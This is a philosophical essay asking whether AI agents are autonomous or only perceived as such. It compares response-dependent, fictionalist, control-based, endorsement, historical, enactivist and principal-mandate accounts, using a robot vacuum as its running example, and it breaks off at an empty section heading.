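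An account of autonomy built on this pattern would count an agent as autonomous if suitable observers, under suitable conditions, would judge it to be so. For colour, Wright requires an attentive observer with normal eyesight, an object in full view, and the light of a cloudy summer noon, and he specifies all of this without mentioning the object's colour. It is much less clear which observers and conditions are suitable for judging autonomy, including whether the observer should read the agent's log first. People rated the fictional assistant Corion as more autonomous when they read that it had feelings, and anyone defending this account would have to decide whether that information helps an observer to judge or distracts her.

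Defining a suitable observer as someone who is good at recognizing autonomous agents would be circular. The account would rely on facts about which agents are autonomous, which are the facts it is supposed to explain. Wright found the same defect when he applied this kind of account to morality. To say when a person's judgement that a remark was "culpably insensitive" could be trusted, he had to require that she already accept the right moral principles.

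Being money is a status, and a status depends on a community's practice rather than on how a thing seems to an observer. A chemist could analyse a twenty-pound note completely without learning that it is money. A tourist who refuses a valid note, or accepts one that the bank has withdrawn, is wrong about the rules or what they cover, and a bank clerk can correct her. The rules may also refer to origin. A forged note isn't money because the rules require notes to come from the issuing bank.

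If autonomy is a status of this sort, made up of authority and responsibility, an engineer who took an agent apart could not tell whether it was autonomous unless she also knew the community's rules. Her findings would be relevant only if the rules made them so, as when a court considers whether a patient was lucid when he signed his will. Accounts of this kind also have to explain how communities establish such statuses.

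### Which side explains the other?

Suppose careful observers judged an agent to be autonomous exactly when it was. They might attribute autonomy to the agent because it is autonomous, or their attributing it might be what makes the agent autonomous. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the same question about piety. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but Socrates holds that the gods love such acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro holds that the acts are pious because the gods love them.

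Wright gave the question a general form. Applied to autonomy, it starts from this statement, in which the double arrow means "if and only if":

If conditions are suitable, then (the agent is autonomous ↔ a suitable observer judges that it is autonomous).

Wright's formula puts the conditions first, restricting it to cases where they already hold, because observing something can change it. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and it turns green when someone switches on the light to judge its colour. If the formula described the chameleon in the dark by what an observer would see in the light, it would give the wrong colour. An agent that behaved differently whenever someone inspected it would require the same restriction.

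Both sides can accept the formula. On Socrates' side, good judgements track the facts, as a thermometer tracks the temperature. On Euthyphro's side, good judgements determine the facts, as a referee's whistle stops play. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright accepts the Euthyphro reading only where four conditions hold:

- Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true by reflection alone.
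- The suitable conditions are spelled out, and do not amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
- They do not presuppose any facts about which things have the property.
- Nothing explains the match better than the idea that the judgements determine the facts.

Colour meets all four conditions. Shape fails the first, because we learn only from experience that careful looking agrees with careful measuring. Pain meets the first three but fails the last. People judge their own pain reliably because they feel it, not because judging creates it.

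Autonomy seems closer to shape. Imagine a woman whom a cult has brainwashed so skilfully that even attentive friends would say she runs her own life. If brainwashing takes away self-governance, as philosophers usually suppose, then we can't know from the concept of autonomy alone that attentive friends will judge correctly. A defender of the Euthyphro reading could add that suitable observers must know about the cult. But informed friends would presumably change their verdict because of what the cult had done to her. It would be odd if the cult's methods took away her self-governance only because informed friends would object to them.

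This argument is not conclusive, since the defender may accept the odd result or deny that history matters. It also allows that observers help give the word "autonomous" its meaning. On Pettit's preferred theory, people learn to use "red" from how things look, but the word may refer to a physical property of surfaces that causes them to look that way. A tomato then looks red because it is red, even though our responses explain why we call that property "red". People may likewise have learned to call one another autonomous from how they respond to one another, while the word refers to some feature of how a person's motives and reasoning are organised. That feature could exist before anybody responded to it.

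Researchers sometimes assume the Socratic answer in passing. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), on how people divide responsibility between human and AI teammates, holds that code, training data and guardrails limit an AI's "actual – and thus perceived – autonomy". The word "thus" implies that perceived autonomy follows from actual autonomy. People may well notice such limits, but the Corion ratings suggest that they also respond to other things.

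Attributions can also change an agent's circumstances, which is easy to confuse with making it autonomous. P10's respect for her companion led her to connect its email account, which increased its operational independence, just as a manager's trust can increase an employee's. But that independence came from the account, and the agent would have had it even if P10 had connected the account by accident. Euthyphro's position requires that the agent's autonomy consist in the attribution itself.

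### Treating an agent as autonomous without believing it

In their interviews with companion builders, Feng, Xiao and Shen asked P10 about giving her agent a camera. She said she would probably refuse even if the images never left her own equipment, because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner, "even if he is just an AI model." P6 felt hurt when her agent forgot things about her, and she also described the lapses as engineering problems. She told the agent she was hurt and then discussed with it how to change the design.

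Neither woman's response depends on a false belief about the software. This matters for policy because SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, focuses largely on making sure users know they are talking to an AI. Feng, Xiao and Shen point out that their participants already knew this. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) also expects disclosure to have little effect, because knowing you are talking to code doesn't change the experience.

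A stick that looks bent in water is therefore a poor model for much of perceived autonomy. Anyone who believed the stick was bent learns otherwise when it is pulled out. A sailor who calls her ship "she" has no such mistake to correct, because she never thought the ship was female. People may likewise treat an agent as if it governed itself without believing that it does, and continue to do so after they have learned everything about it.

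Such treatment can still do harm. *Rethinking personhood and agency* reports studies in which people who saw more agency in an AI system felt less in control themselves, although their actual control had not changed. But treatment can be harmful without being mistaken. To say that P10 was mistaken in arranging for her agent to keep its letters private, we would need a view about what privacy is for, such as the view that only a being with something of its own to protect can have privacy. She might be wrong by that standard without believing anything false about how the software works.

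### Autonomy according to the fiction

Fictionalists think that much of our dealing with AI is make-believe, like the game in which children jump from cushion to cushion because the floor is lava, without believing that they will burn. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argued that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within such a game. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, extended the idea to the life that people imagine for an artificial agent, including what it does when they are not looking. An AI companion that reports how it spent the afternoon gives its user material for this game.

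The version that deals most directly with agents is Fisher's *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, which puts the phrase "according to the fiction" in front of statements about AI agents. According to the fiction, Spider-Man saved New York, but it does not follow that anyone really did. In the same way, an agent may be responsible for an error according to the fiction without being responsible for anything in reality. The storytellers are the developers, who write the agent's persona, goals and limits. Fisher compares agents to historical dramas because, unlike most fiction, their output is supposed to be true and their commands have real effects.

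This explains how people can treat an agent as responsible without believing anything false. It also allows for two kinds of mistake. A user may forget that she is dealing with a fiction, as Fisher fears bereaved people will do with a "grief bot" modelled on a dead relative. Or she may get the fiction itself wrong, for instance by blaming the agent when the developers have said explicitly that the user is responsible for the result. She could discover the second mistake by reading what the developers wrote.

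Fisher recommends the fiction because he thinks it can fill responsibility gaps, where something goes wrong and nobody is responsible. He imagines a psychiatric patient who receives the wrong drug on an AI agent's advice. The psychiatrist did not make the decision, and the agent cannot bear blame as a person can. He argues that if everyone had understood from the start that the agent was a fictional provider of care, they would have been less inclined to defer to it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the system of care would take responsibility for its output.

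The main objection is that fictional accountability does nothing for the patient. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) raises a version of it. Pretending that a chatbot is telling her something may be useful to a user because it directs her attention to the world outside the game, but pretending that it has apologized only tells her more about an imaginary character. It is unclear why she should value that apology once the game is over. The same seems true of accountability. A patient who has taken the wrong drug wants someone to explain what happened, compensate her and change the procedure, and a fictional nurse can do these things only in the story.

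Fisher could reply that the fiction is valuable because of the real arrangements that come with it. In his example, though, the psychiatrist and the system of care end up responsible, and a hospital could give them that responsibility by contract, without the fiction.

Fisher's treatment of autonomy is less tidy than his treatment of responsibility. He says that AI agents exist only according to the fiction, but also that they "in fact perform tasks autonomously". These claims are compatible if the second is about operational independence, which software can have even if no agent really exists. Self-governance would then belong inside the fiction, where he already places intention and motivation. But Fisher does not himself distinguish operational independence from self-governance. To justify leaving self-governance inside the fiction, he would also need an account of what real self-governance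 requires, which fictionalism does not provide.

It is also doubtful that everybody is pretending. Some behaviour does suggest pretence. Neuroscience News reports a study that uses fictionalism to explain why people become attached to a chatbot yet feel no guilt about wiping its memory. But P10 spoke of what her agent "decided" with no sign that she was pretending, and the Bennett School of Public Policy quotes a Reddit user who said of her AI companion, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that fictionalism offers insight into such relationships but deny that it resolves the ethical worries about them, such as dependency and delusion.

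*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) rejects the comparison with fiction. It argues that the characters that emerge when people talk with language models are real, and that they differ in kind from characters like Frodo Baggins. If that is right, P10's companion is not a fictional individual, but it might still lack autonomy, because a real thing can fail to govern itself.

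### The comparison with consciousness

The stick seems a better model for consciousness than for autonomy, at least as far as other people's impressions go. *Pseudo-Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Prestes, 2026) compares several researchers' views on machine consciousness. In 2023, David Chalmers thought the language models of the time were probably not conscious, but that their successors might be. Anil Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on the present course because he thinks consciousness depends on biological organisation. Giulio Tononi and colleagues hold that a machine that matched every function of a conscious being might still have only "pseudo-consciousness". Despite their disagreements, all of them accept that impressive behaviour does not settle whether a system is conscious.

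*Generative Confidants* (2026) cites philosophers whose warnings about "seemingly conscious AI" depend on the same distinction. They worry that people will attribute experience to systems that show only its outward signs. Nobody in this debate suggests that widespread agreement that a system feels pain would make it feel pain.

Agreement among observers is less obviously irrelevant to autonomy than to consciousness. A parliament can lower the age of majority and so give a seventeen-year-old the authority to sign her own contracts, but it can't make her any better at resisting her friends or sticking to a plan. The new law gives her some autonomy if autonomy is partly a standing to decide for oneself and answer for the result, but not if it is only an ability to govern oneself. So the case of consciousness can't settle how autonomy relates to observers, although if autonomy required consciousness,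 at least that part of it would be independent of what anyone thought.

### Three tests for an account of autonomy

An agent can seem autonomous when it is not, or be autonomous without seeming so. The table gives an example of each combination of perceived and genuine autonomy, assuming that ordinary adults govern themselves.

| | Genuinely autonomous | Not genuinely autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived as autonomous** | A programmer whose colleagues trust her to set her own priorities | A companion app that sends a fixed message at eight each morning, which its user takes for a decision to write |
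| **Not perceived as autonomous** | A future AI agent that meets the correct conditions, whatever they are, while running as a backup job that nobody examines | A kitchen chair |

Mistakes like the app user's are easy to make. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers readily described the movements as intentional actions. Even the chair can briefly be perceived as autonomous, if it collapses under somebody who then kicks it as though it had meant harm.

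The backup job is imaginary, and someone who thinks autonomy depends on observers may suspect that the example assumes the point at issue. A more ordinary case is a support worker whose customers all take her for a chatbot. She does not stop governing herself when she logs on for her shift. She and her colleagues know she is a person, so the backup job is the purer example, but it would be strange if her autonomy while typing depended on whether anybody was thinking about it.

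These cases suggest three demands on any account of autonomy, the separation tests:

1. It must allow false attributions, so that people can treat the companion app as autonomous when it is not.
2. It must allow unnoticed autonomy, so that the backup job can be autonomous while nobody takes it to be.
3. It must say what makes the mistaken party mistaken, beyond the bare fact that somebody else disagrees.

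The tests do not require autonomy to be as independent of observers as the shape of a stick. Colour passes all three, even if it is response-dependent. A white wall under a red lamp can fool people, a tomato in a dark cellar is red, and someone who misjudges a colour is wrong because normal observers in good light would see it differently. Wright's version even allows a whole population to be wrong. If everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, tomatoes could stay red, because the standard is how normal observers actually are now.

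An account of autonomy fails if it makes an agent autonomous for anyone who treats it as autonomous. Neither the user of the companion app nor a neighbour who treated the same app as an alarm clock could then be wrong. It would be only slightly better to say that an agent is autonomous whenever most people treat it as autonomous. A minority could then be wrong, but the backup job could not be autonomous until most people had heard of it.

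The gap is one of appearance and reality if that means only that people can be wrong about which agents are autonomous. This leaves open whether people's responses also help to make an agent autonomous, and an account on which they do may still pass the tests. A banknote lost behind a sofa is still money, even though nobody knows it is there, because the rules cover every note of its kind. A community's rules about autonomy might cover the backup job in the same way, if they referred to some feature of the job other than whether anyone had noticed it.

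## What would make an agent autonomous whatever anyone thought of it?

A support worker whose customers mistake her for a chatbot still governs herself, which suggests that her autonomy depends on facts about her rather than on what they believe. Philosophers and scientists disagree about which facts make an agent autonomous, but observers can be wrong about any of those they propose. Some look at how the agent controls its behaviour, and others at its motives and reasoning, where its values came from, whether it has to keep itself alive, or who has authority over it.

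A robot vacuum cleaner is simple enough to show what each account requires. Suppose one steers around furniture using a bumper and a few sensors, maps a family's flat over its first weeks, and returns to its charging dock when the battery runs low. The children have named it and say it does what it likes.

### Causing and controlling

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses ballistic flight and remote control to show that causing something differs from controlling it. A gunner controls where a shell goes until it leaves the barrel. After that, wind and gravity still affect its path, but nobody controls it. The pilot of a remote-controlled plane keeps control because she watches where it goes and corrects its course. Dennett understands free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and he holds that this ability does not depend on whether the universe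 is deterministic.

A controller of this kind needs feedback. It has to detect the current state, compare it with a target, and act to reduce the difference. Wheeler, who holds that governance in a machine simply means control, gives the example of the Watt governor on a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

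If a child drives the family's robot vacuum from a phone, the child controls it. When the vacuum runs on its own, it controls itself to some extent, because it detects chairs and turns away from them. If a clockwork vacuum follows one fixed path, its spring causes every turn, but nothing controls it once it has set off. Somebody could arrange the furniture so that the clockwork vacuum appeared to avoid the chairs, but anyone who thought it was steering would be wrong. Moving a chair into its path would show that it doesn't respond to chairs.

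An agent can control itself without controlling everything that affects it. Wheeler, drawing on Dennett's earlier book *Elbow Room*, describes a footballer who allows for the wind and scores from a free kick. She controls the kick even though she doesn't control the wind. Other people can also influence a self-controlling agent through its surroundings without taking over its controls. If the family lays a barrier strip across the kitchen door, they determine where the vacuum goes, but it still steers itself.

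Incompatibilists would object that this kind of self-control is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people fail to govern themselves whenever events beyond their control determine their motives, and that mind control is just a vivid example of this. Dennett's distinction suggests a reply. A brainwasher watches his victim and corrects her when she strays, which the distant past cannot do even if it caused everything she does.

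A more troublesome objection for anyone interested in machines is that self-control is too easy a test, since even a steam engine's governor passes it. In *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) surveyed how researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike artificial systems, used the word "autonomy". They found that definitions based on behaviour were often trivially easy to meet, and they quote one meant to cover both human beings and thermostats. They warned that such an inclusive concept may end up meaning nothing.

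Dennett accepts most of this consequence. In the abstract of his lecture *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness* (2018), he attributes simple autonomy to bacteria, oak trees and ants. It requires them to track what matters to them, but not to be conscious, "unless we want to call automatic elevators conscious". Human autonomy is then the same basic ability with a great deal added. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open which additions separate a person from a vacuum cleaner.

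### Three aspects of control

*Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) starts from two intuitions that seem to conflict. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had explained an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it. The ant seems less autonomous once we know this, because the terrain determines where it goes. But some roboticists of the early 1990s thought that a machine following a stored plan was a mere puppet. They considered a robot more autonomous if its physical structure suited it to its surroundings, so that it needed no plan.

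Boden reconciled the two by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. On this view, an agent is more autonomous the more its past, and not just its present surroundings, shapes what it does, the more its controlling mechanisms arose within it, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Wheeler later borrowed these three aspects.

The vacuum does fairly well on the first, because two identical machines that spend a month in different flats will then take different routes through the same hallway. It does badly on self-generation, because engineers wrote its steering and mapping software. As for reflection, it might record that cleaning in spirals misses the corners and switch to rows, but it cannot reconsider whether cleaning the corners matters.

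A machine can do better on self-generation. Boden describes simulated robots whose neural networks evolved over many generations. Each began with whiskers and two eyes. If a task did not require the whiskers, the network could lose its links to them, and the eyes could take over the neural units that had served the whiskers. On a very simple task, one eye could lose its links as well. Nobody designed the resulting arrangement, although the researchers had chosen the task.

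Wheeler suggests picturing the three aspects as the axes of a space in which every system has a position. People can then overestimate or underestimate an agent's autonomy even without a sharp line between autonomous and non-autonomous agents.

In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, the philosopher J. T. Ismael (2010) gives a reason to doubt that self-generated order has much to do with self-government. Each termite in a colony responds only to its immediate surroundings, yet the colony builds elaborate structures and organises foraging trips as if something were directing the work. Ismael contrasts the colony with a ship whose crew follow equally simple scripts. One takes a sighting, another sets a sail, and we may suppose that nobody on board, including the captain, has a plan for the whole voyage. But on the ship, all the information comes together on a map. The crew plot the ship's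 position, compare it with the destination and issue commands. The next sightings show what those commands achieved, and new information may lead to a change of destination.

By Ismael's standard, the ship governs itself, while the colony only organises itself. The family's vacuum has a small version of the ship's loop, since it locates itself on a floor plan, steers toward the dock and checks its progress. It can change destination when its battery runs low, but only to one its designers provided for.

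Wheeler's version of Boden's account can accommodate the objection. He grants that self-organisation is not sufficient for autonomy, because many things that aren't agents have it, including some chemical reactions. A termite colony scores well on self-generation but poorly on reflection. But to say whether it is more autonomous overall than the vacuum, we would need to know how much each aspect counts, and Boden offers no formula. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo endorse her idea of degrees of autonomy but say measuring them is a considerable challenge.

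### Endorsing one's own motives

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherentist accounts, an agent governs herself if the motive she acts on agrees with her own point of view. An addict who is content with her craving therefore governs herself, even if she could not resist the drug, while an addict who hates the same craving but gives in to it does not. In Harry Frankfurt's version, the best known, a person's point of view consists of her highest-order desires about which of her other desires should move her to act.

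Suppose a robot vacuum has, loosely speaking, a desire to collect dust and a desire to save its battery. One afternoon the desire to collect dust is stronger, and the vacuum cleans until its battery runs out. If an engineer had given it a stored preference for saving battery over collecting dust, the afternoon would count as a failure of self-government. If she had stored the opposite preference, it would count as a success, even though the vacuum moved in exactly the same way. It is hard to believe that one stored number could make so much difference to whether the vacuum governs itself.

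A second-order desire is one more desire, and a person might feel as alienated from it as a reluctant addict does from her craving. If it represents her point of view only because a third-order desire supports it, the third needs a fourth, and the regress never ends. The philosopher Gary Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt in 1975 and proposed that an agent's point of view consists instead in her judgements about what is worth doing. Michael Bratman has since appealed to her longer-term plans.

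Frankfurt replied that the series can end at a point that isn't arbitrary. Someone who has checked a sum and found no reason for doubt can stop checking, though she could always check again. Similarly, a person can settle on a desire decisively when she finds nothing in herself that opposes it. The vacuum also detects nothing that opposes its stored preference, but only because it has no means of looking. So the reply seems to work only for agents that could have discovered a conflict if there had been one, and that ability requires more than layers of desires.

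Coherentist accounts also make an agent's opinion of itself more important than anybody else's. The contented addict would stop governing herself if she disapproved of her addiction, but not if a bystander did. Other people's opinions may still affect her autonomy by changing her opinion of herself. Boden quotes workers who told the interviewer Studs Terkel that their jobs had turned them into robots, and she thinks that people can lose some of their autonomy by coming to see themselves as machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that people need self-respect and self-trust to form a point of view of their own, and that others can prevent them from developing these. In such cases, being treated as a machine may damage a person's capacity for self-government, though the capacity still belongs to that person.

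### Responding to reasons

Reasons-responsive accounts require more than inner harmony. They hold that an agent governs itself only if its motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what it does. A robot vacuum responds to a few reasons, since it stops at the top of the stairs and returns to its dock when its battery is low. But a baby asleep in the next room is a good reason to wait, and the vacuum would not respond to it unless someone had added a quiet setting.

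A critic could say that these accounts confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. A gambler who trusts a foolish system still seems to be running her own life, just as a bad government still governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one reply, which an example makes clearer. Suppose a woman determined to feed her dog well gives it grapes, not knowing they can poison dogs. She has authorised feeding the dog well but not poisoning it, so in a sense she hasn't authorised what she is doing.

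This reply covers people who are ignorant of the facts, but not a gambler who knows the odds and doesn't care about losing. On responsiveness-to-reasoning accounts, an agent needs only to be able to evaluate its motives in light of its other beliefs and desires, and to adjust them accordingly. On these accounts, the gambler governs herself if she would give up her betting system on finding that it conflicted with something she cared about more.

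Even on the modest account, an agent can be wrong about its own autonomy. Reasoning has standards, and people can fail to meet them without noticing. Someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her attitudes may go through the steps of reflection but always return to what her teachers told her. She would sincerely report that she had thought her attitudes over for herself. So an agent's honest answer about whether it governs itself would not settle the matter.

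Dennett (1996) argues in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that a morally responsible agent must respond to reasons and also have higher-order states, meaning beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to have such states. Dennett credits Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had just beaten Garry Kasparov in a game of chess, with beliefs and desires about chess, and he gives it, rather than its designers, the credit for winning. But Deep Blue could not notice and criticise the patterns in its own play, and it avoided searching the same line twice only because its designers had built in that policy.

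HAL's makers had trained him for his mission, which raises the question of when training becomes brainwashing. Dennett answers that a trained agent can still think for itself, meaning that it can be "moved by reasons" such as new evidence. On this view, it doesn't matter that somebody else gave the agent its values, provided the agent can still reconsider them.

### Values that somebody else installed

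The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks it does matter. In his 1995 example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who secretly wipe out Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves her work, and when she reflects on her new life she approves of it, as Ann would.

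Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, examining an agent's present state could never be enough to show that it governs itself. An investigator would also have to find out how the agent acquired its values.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this idea to machines. They observe that people who deny that robots can be responsible usually name some capacity robots lack, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. So Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that the roboticists succeed, and imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and critically reflects on its values and identifies with those it finds best supported. They argue that even this robot might not be autonomous, because of how it acquired its values.

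Mele's term "pro-attitude" covers values, preferences and other favourable attitudes. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents it from getting rid of the attitude or greatly weakening it. If an agent has an unsheddable pro-attitude and did not arrange this for itself, Mele counts the attitude as compelled, and a compelled attitude is not authentically the agent's own. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument then runs as follows:

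1. A robot will do nothing, and will not even learn, unless it has some objective to begin with.
2. Its makers have to supply that objective, for example as a reward function, a rule that scores how well the robot is doing.
3. The robot seems unable to shed this objective, which guides whatever it learns later.
4. The objective is therefore compelled, and actions that are rooted in it are not fully the robot's own.

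Suppose the vacuum learns by trial and error, and its reward function gives it a point for every gram of dust it collects. After a month, it may have learned that the best time to clean the hall is just after the children come home, which would surprise its designers. But it learned this because cleaning then earns it more points for dust, and no amount of learning will give it a different goal.

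Human values have outside origins too, which is the obvious objection to Hakli and Mäkelä's view and to anyone who calls an agent's autonomy fake because its aims came from training. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether something outside the agent determined its character. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could shed its installed values as the son shed the ones his father gave him.

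This reply makes the argument depend on its third step, which is questionable. A robot must start with some objective, but that doesn't mean it must keep that one. It might acquire several objectives and revise each in light of the others, so that it always had some objective but could give up any particular one. Hakli and Mäkelä would need to show that no robot could be built this way, but they say only that the programmed attitudes seem unsheddable.

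People also have attitudes they did not choose and cannot give up. Most people could not shed their aversion to severe pain, and many parents could not stop caring about their children. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exempt these attitudes by arguing that evolution, unlike a programmer, is not an agent, because they accept that a compelling influence need not be an agent. They would have to say either that a mother who rescues her child is not acting on a value of her own, or that some compelled values do not undermine autonomy. If they accept the second option for people, the same might be true of some compelled values in robots.

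Dennett rejects the historical condition altogether. In his essay on HAL, he imagines an android whose makers have given it detailed memories of a life it never lived. He argues that the android would have exactly the same capabilities and dispositions as a being that had lived that life, so it would deserve the same moral standing. By this reasoning, Beth is as autonomous as Ann, as long as her new values remain open to new evidence and considerations.

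That seems hard to accept about Beth, partly because the dean has destroyed values that were hers. The android had no earlier values to lose. But Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place, and he counts those values as compelled too, although there was no earlier agent for the devil to bypass. So people who are sure that the dean took away Beth's autonomy could still disagree about the android.

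### Norms that come from staying alive

A bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever a biologist thinks. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, base their account of autonomy on this fact. On their account, an autonomous system continually produces and maintains itself (autopoiesis), and its standards of success and failure come from its need to keep going.

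Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, use this idea to compare kinds of AI by asking whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. A program that learns from examples labelled by people meets neither condition, because people's labels determine what is correct. A thermostat-like controller continuously measures how far it is from its target, but somebody else sets the target. A reinforcement learner learns from rewards for what it does. It can judge a whole course of action by its results, including delayed ones, but its reward function still comes from outside.

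Some researchers have reduced this dependence, for example by rewarding a program for improving its own predictions. Rafiee and Sutton think such methods bring evaluation closer to the agent but still don't give it standards that arise from its own organisation.

The vacuum returns to its dock because it needs power to clean, and cleaning matters to the family. It doesn't make or repair its own parts, and an empty battery does not destroy it. The family could leave it in a cupboard for a year, charge it and find the same machine. A visitor who compares it to an animal going to find food may think it is looking after itself, but the family's needs explain its behaviour.

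The usual complaint about this account is that it excludes too much, the reverse of the complaint about self-control. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether the system produces its own identity. They think the constitutive approach is more precise but applies mainly to living organisms, so it rules out most artificial agents. Francisco Varela, one of the biologists who developed the idea of autopoiesis, maintained that it has no intermediate degrees. If he was right, the account also makes autonomy all-or-nothing.

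Enactivists have tried to keep the principle while loosening its tie to biology. Varela proposed a broader class of autonomous systems, whose processes depend on one another and together make the system a distinct unit, but don't necessarily build it physically. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines behavioural autonomy as an agent's keeping certain essential variables within the limits of viability by adjusting how it interacts with its environment, at a level separate from metabolism. An artificial agent could perhaps meet that condition, but someone must say which variables are essential to a machine. Rafiee and Sutton leave this open, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned skill as candidates. If an engineer picks one, the machine's norms again come from outside it.

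Even if the account can extend to machines, it has trouble with some people. A hunger striker who risks death for a cause clearly seems to govern herself, but by standards other than staying alive. An enactivist could reply that she is maintaining a moral or political identity instead of a biological one. That may be true, but then the account needs to explain what makes this identity hers, which the theories of endorsement and history were meant to do.

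### Freedom from a principal

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines an agent as autonomous when no principal holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from. To count as an agent, a system must have perception, intent, constraints, feedback, and some way of weighing what matters in the situation. The paper's example of an autonomous agent is one that learns a game by playing against itself.

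It is doubtful that the vacuum meets all five requirements, but suppose it does. As long as the family can tell it what to clean, it is a delegated agent, even if they haven't given it an instruction for months. Now suppose they move out and give up their authority over it, and the landlord becomes its owner without taking on a mandate. The vacuum keeps cleaning the empty flat. By this definition it has become autonomous, although its goals, software and routes haven't changed.

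The landlord can still switch the agent off, a power the paper treats as a matter of ownership and keeps separate from the mandate. A mandate determines what an agent is entitled to do for somebody, while an owner keeps the agent running and can stop it. The owner and the party who gives the mandate can be different, as when a software company runs an agent that works for a customer. The principal is responsible for a delegated agent, and the owner is responsible for an autonomous one.

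It seems wrong to say that a robot vacuum begins to govern itself because its owners moved house and left it behind. Being under someone's authority doesn't seem to end self-government either, since employees still govern themselves at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who fails to govern herself to a political leader who has official status but no real power to make decisions. The abandoned vacuum is in a somewhat similar position, because nobody else has authority over it but it has gained no new power over its own motives.

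A defender of the 2026 definition could answer that "autonomy" has more than one legitimate use. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose distinctions Hakli and Mäkelä adopt, listed four things the word can mean when applied to a person: the capacity to govern oneself, actually doing so, an ideal of character based on it, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. The 2026 definition is closest to the last, though it requires only that nobody else have authority over the agent, not that the agent have a right to govern itself. The definition is useful for deciding who must answer for what an agent does, but it counts the wrong machines as autonomous if it is used as an account of self-governance.

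The definition also makes autonomy depend on people in a way the other accounts don't. A mandate exists because people grant it, and it ends when they withdraw it. The children's opinion that the vacuum does as it likes doesn't affect its status, but a decision by whoever has authority over it does. People can still be mistaken about that status. The family might believe they had given up their authority even though the agreement they signed was void.

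### Which attributions are errors?

Each of these accounts explains how people can mistakenly attribute autonomy to an agent or overlook it, but a judgement that is correct on one account can be false on another. Someone who thinks that Beth still governs herself after the brainwashing is right if endorsement is enough and wrong if history matters. A biologist who calls a bacterium autonomous is right by Dennett's standard for simple autonomy and by the enactivists' standard, but wrong if autonomy requires weighing reasons. The game-playing agent is autonomous if nobody has a mandate over it, but Hakli and Mäkelä would presumably say that its desire to win is not its own.

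The evidence that would expose an error also differs. Moving a chair is a good way to test self-control, but it doesn't show whether Beth's values are her own.

| Account | What makes an agent autonomous | A false attribution | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | It detects and corrects its own course | Crediting the clockwork vacuum with avoiding chairs that someone has arranged around its path | Moving a chair |
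| Three aspects | Its past shapes its mechanisms, which it partly generates and can revise | Thinking that a vacuum learned its route at home when the factory had loaded it | Watching a new vacuum from the same factory take the same route |
| Endorsement | Its motives agree with its own point of view | Taking an addict who hates her craving for a contented one | Learning which of her desires she wants to act on |
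| Reasons | Its motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons | Thinking that a cult member weighs the arguments when none could move her | Giving her strong new evidence |
| History | It did not get its values through compulsion | Thinking that Beth's love of long hours is her own | Tracing how she came to have it |
| Self-maintenance | Its standards arise from its need to keep itself going | Thinking that the vacuum returns to its dock in order to survive | Leaving it uncharged for a year and finding it intact |
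| Retained authority | No principal holds a mandate over it | Calling the vacuum autonomous because nobody has given it an instruction for months | Finding that the family can still direct it |

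## Do today's AI agents meet the conditions?

The overnight coding agent meets a simple condition for self-control, because it reads the error messages from a failed test and adjusts its next edit. Philosophers disagree about whether agents like it meet more demanding conditions. In 2025, three concluded that current AI systems lack autonomy and even genuine agency, while another concluded that some of them already have a kind of free will.

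### Three reasons for saying no

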